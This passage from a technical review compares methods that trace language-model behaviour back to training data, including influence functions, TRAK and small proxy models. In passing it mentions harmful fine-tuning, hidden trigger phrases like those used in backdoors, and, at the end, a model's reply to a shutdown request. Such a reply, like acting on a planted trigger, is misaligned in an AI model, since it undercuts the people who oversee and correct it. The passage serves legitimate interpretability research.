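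Chang and colleagues describe this as a gap between attribution, meaning finding statements of a fact, and causal influence. But taking one extra training step on a finished model is a different intervention from removing training data. A model that has already learned a fact from a sentence may gain little from seeing it again, even if it would never have learned the fact without that sentence. The one-step test also favours TrackStar because TrackStar compares gradients, which is a way to predict the effect of a single training step. The result shows that TrackStar finds text that can still change the finished model, but not which text the model needed to learn the fact.

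Retrieval scores also depend on how many sentences are searched. TRAK scored 0.401 in a reproduction of an earlier test with only 300 unrelated sentences per fact, but 0.001 when the search covered all 19.6 million sentences.

### When influence scores miss obvious examples

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports worse failures in fine-tuned models. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Mistral on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples, then asked which training example had most influenced a harmful response. They compared three gradient-based methods with a simple search for training examples that produce similar activity inside the model.

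When half of the 40 training examples were harmful, the gradient methods ranked a harmful one first for more than 92% of Llama-2's harmful responses. With 20 harmful examples among 250, they did so for between 0.1% and 7.3% of the responses, below the 8% expected from picking at random, while the similarity search did so for 97.7%. The similarity search was also better at finding training examples that contained the same hidden trigger phrase as a test prompt, or that taught the same kind of task.

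The team assumed that the most influential examples were the ones in the same category as the test prompt. For harmful responses, their other results support this assumption for the group as a whole. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 90% of the test prompts after training on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, but to fewer than 1% after training on harmless examples alone. So the harmful examples did cause the behaviour, and the gradient methods failed to find them. The experiment doesn't show the effect of removing any one of the 20 harmful examples, which could be close to zero if training on the other 19 produces the same behaviour.

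Li and colleagues offer several explanations. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and argue that the Hessian then has curvature in few directions. Damping dominates in the other directions, so the corrected scores barely differ from scores that ignore curvature. They also found that the scores' accuracy was unstable as training converged.

Their most fundamental explanation is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. As evidence, they show that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama-2's parameters the same distance, 0.13, although only the harmful examples made the model unsafe. But an influence estimate also depends on the gradient of the test loss, so two shifts of equal length can have very different predicted effects. The choice of measured behaviour may still be a problem, but this comparison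 doesn't show that it is.

### Redundancy, distractors and confident predictions

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested possible causes of failure one at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts that it could not have learned elsewhere. In one task, each fact was a new function that always returned the same value. They varied how many documents described each function and sometimes added distractors, documents worded like the test question but about an irrelevant function.

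Recall here is the share of the correct documents that a method ranked at the top. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors lowered EK-FAC's recall further and reduced TRAK's almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names. On a second task, which used invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient method had a recall above 0.32.

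Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the loss. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

When the model predicts a token with a probability of 0.99, the factor $1-p$ makes the token's gradient a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds. Once the model has learned a fact, it often assigns high probability to the tokens that state it, so those tokens hardly affect the document's score. Averaging over the whole document reduces their effect further.

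The team switched to the gradient of the log-odds, which drops the factor $1-p$, and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with distractors, comparing gradients without a Hessian had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, using the log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

They then tested removal on a different set of facts by deleting the highest-ranked documents and retraining with eight seeds. For TRAK, the largest removal lowered accuracy by 40% with the log-odds, compared with 8% with the original scores. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the fall from 30% to 46%. Keeping only the top tokens had greatly improved retrieval on the invented facts, but once they used the log-odds, it changed the fall in accuracy on this set by at most six percentage points in either direction.

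The log-odds score is, strictly, a less faithful derivative than the original score, but it is better at finding the documents whose removal lowers accuracy. This suggests that a more faithful derivative isn't always a better guide to the effect of removal. The influence function properly includes the factor $1-p$, which gives little weight to examples that the finished model already fits, such as the coffee receipt. Dropping the factor restores weight to these examples, which the model has finished learning from. The new scores still don't predict how far accuracy will fall.

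### Retraining a smaller model instead

Retraining tests take a lot of computing, even for small models. Dai's team used about 5,700 GPU hours to train 270 models with different data removed, each with only 67 million parameters. One alternative is to retrain a small proxy model without the data and assume that a large model would respond in the same way.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption for whole datasets. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, such as books, scientific papers and Wikipedia, and measured each model's loss on six sets of test text. They then checked whether the datasets that led to a low loss in a small model also did so in the largest one.

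A proxy with 57 million parameters took 175 times less computation to train than the large model. Its losses explained between 89% and 99% of the variation in the large model's losses on five of the six test sets, and 65% on SQuAD, a set of reading questions. Agreement was weaker for the smallest proxies on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It was also less consistent for individual SQuAD questions. A proxy could be useful even when its answers were no better than guesses, because its loss still changed with the training data.

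*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports, from more than 20,000 training runs, that small proxy models trained with standard learning rates often ranked datasets in an order unrelated or even opposite to the large model's. Proxies trained with very small learning rates had rank correlations with the large model above 0.92 for all three model architectures. A proxy therefore needs its own training settings, because copying the large model's can give the wrong ranking.

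Both studies compare whole datasets, whose effects are far larger than the effect of removing a few documents. Khaddaj and colleagues did test attribution for individual examples, but only with image classifiers. TRAK scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the effects of training data on the largest ImageNet network almost as well as its own scores did, with a linear datamodeling score of 0.19 instead of 0.21, but accuracy was low in both cases.

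Other results suggest that large and small language models learn from different text. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, larger models had more high-scoring passages that stated the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues found that for reflexive pronouns, the share of high-scoring sentences with the removed property was much higher in models trained on less data. These are differences in scores, not in measured effects of removal, so they don't prove that results from a proxy model would be misleading. But a proxy is least convincing for behaviour that appears only in large models. If someone removed the stories about Hal and retrained an 810-million-parameter model, its reply to the shutdown request might not change, because the highest-scoring text for a model of that size had little to do with machines or survival.
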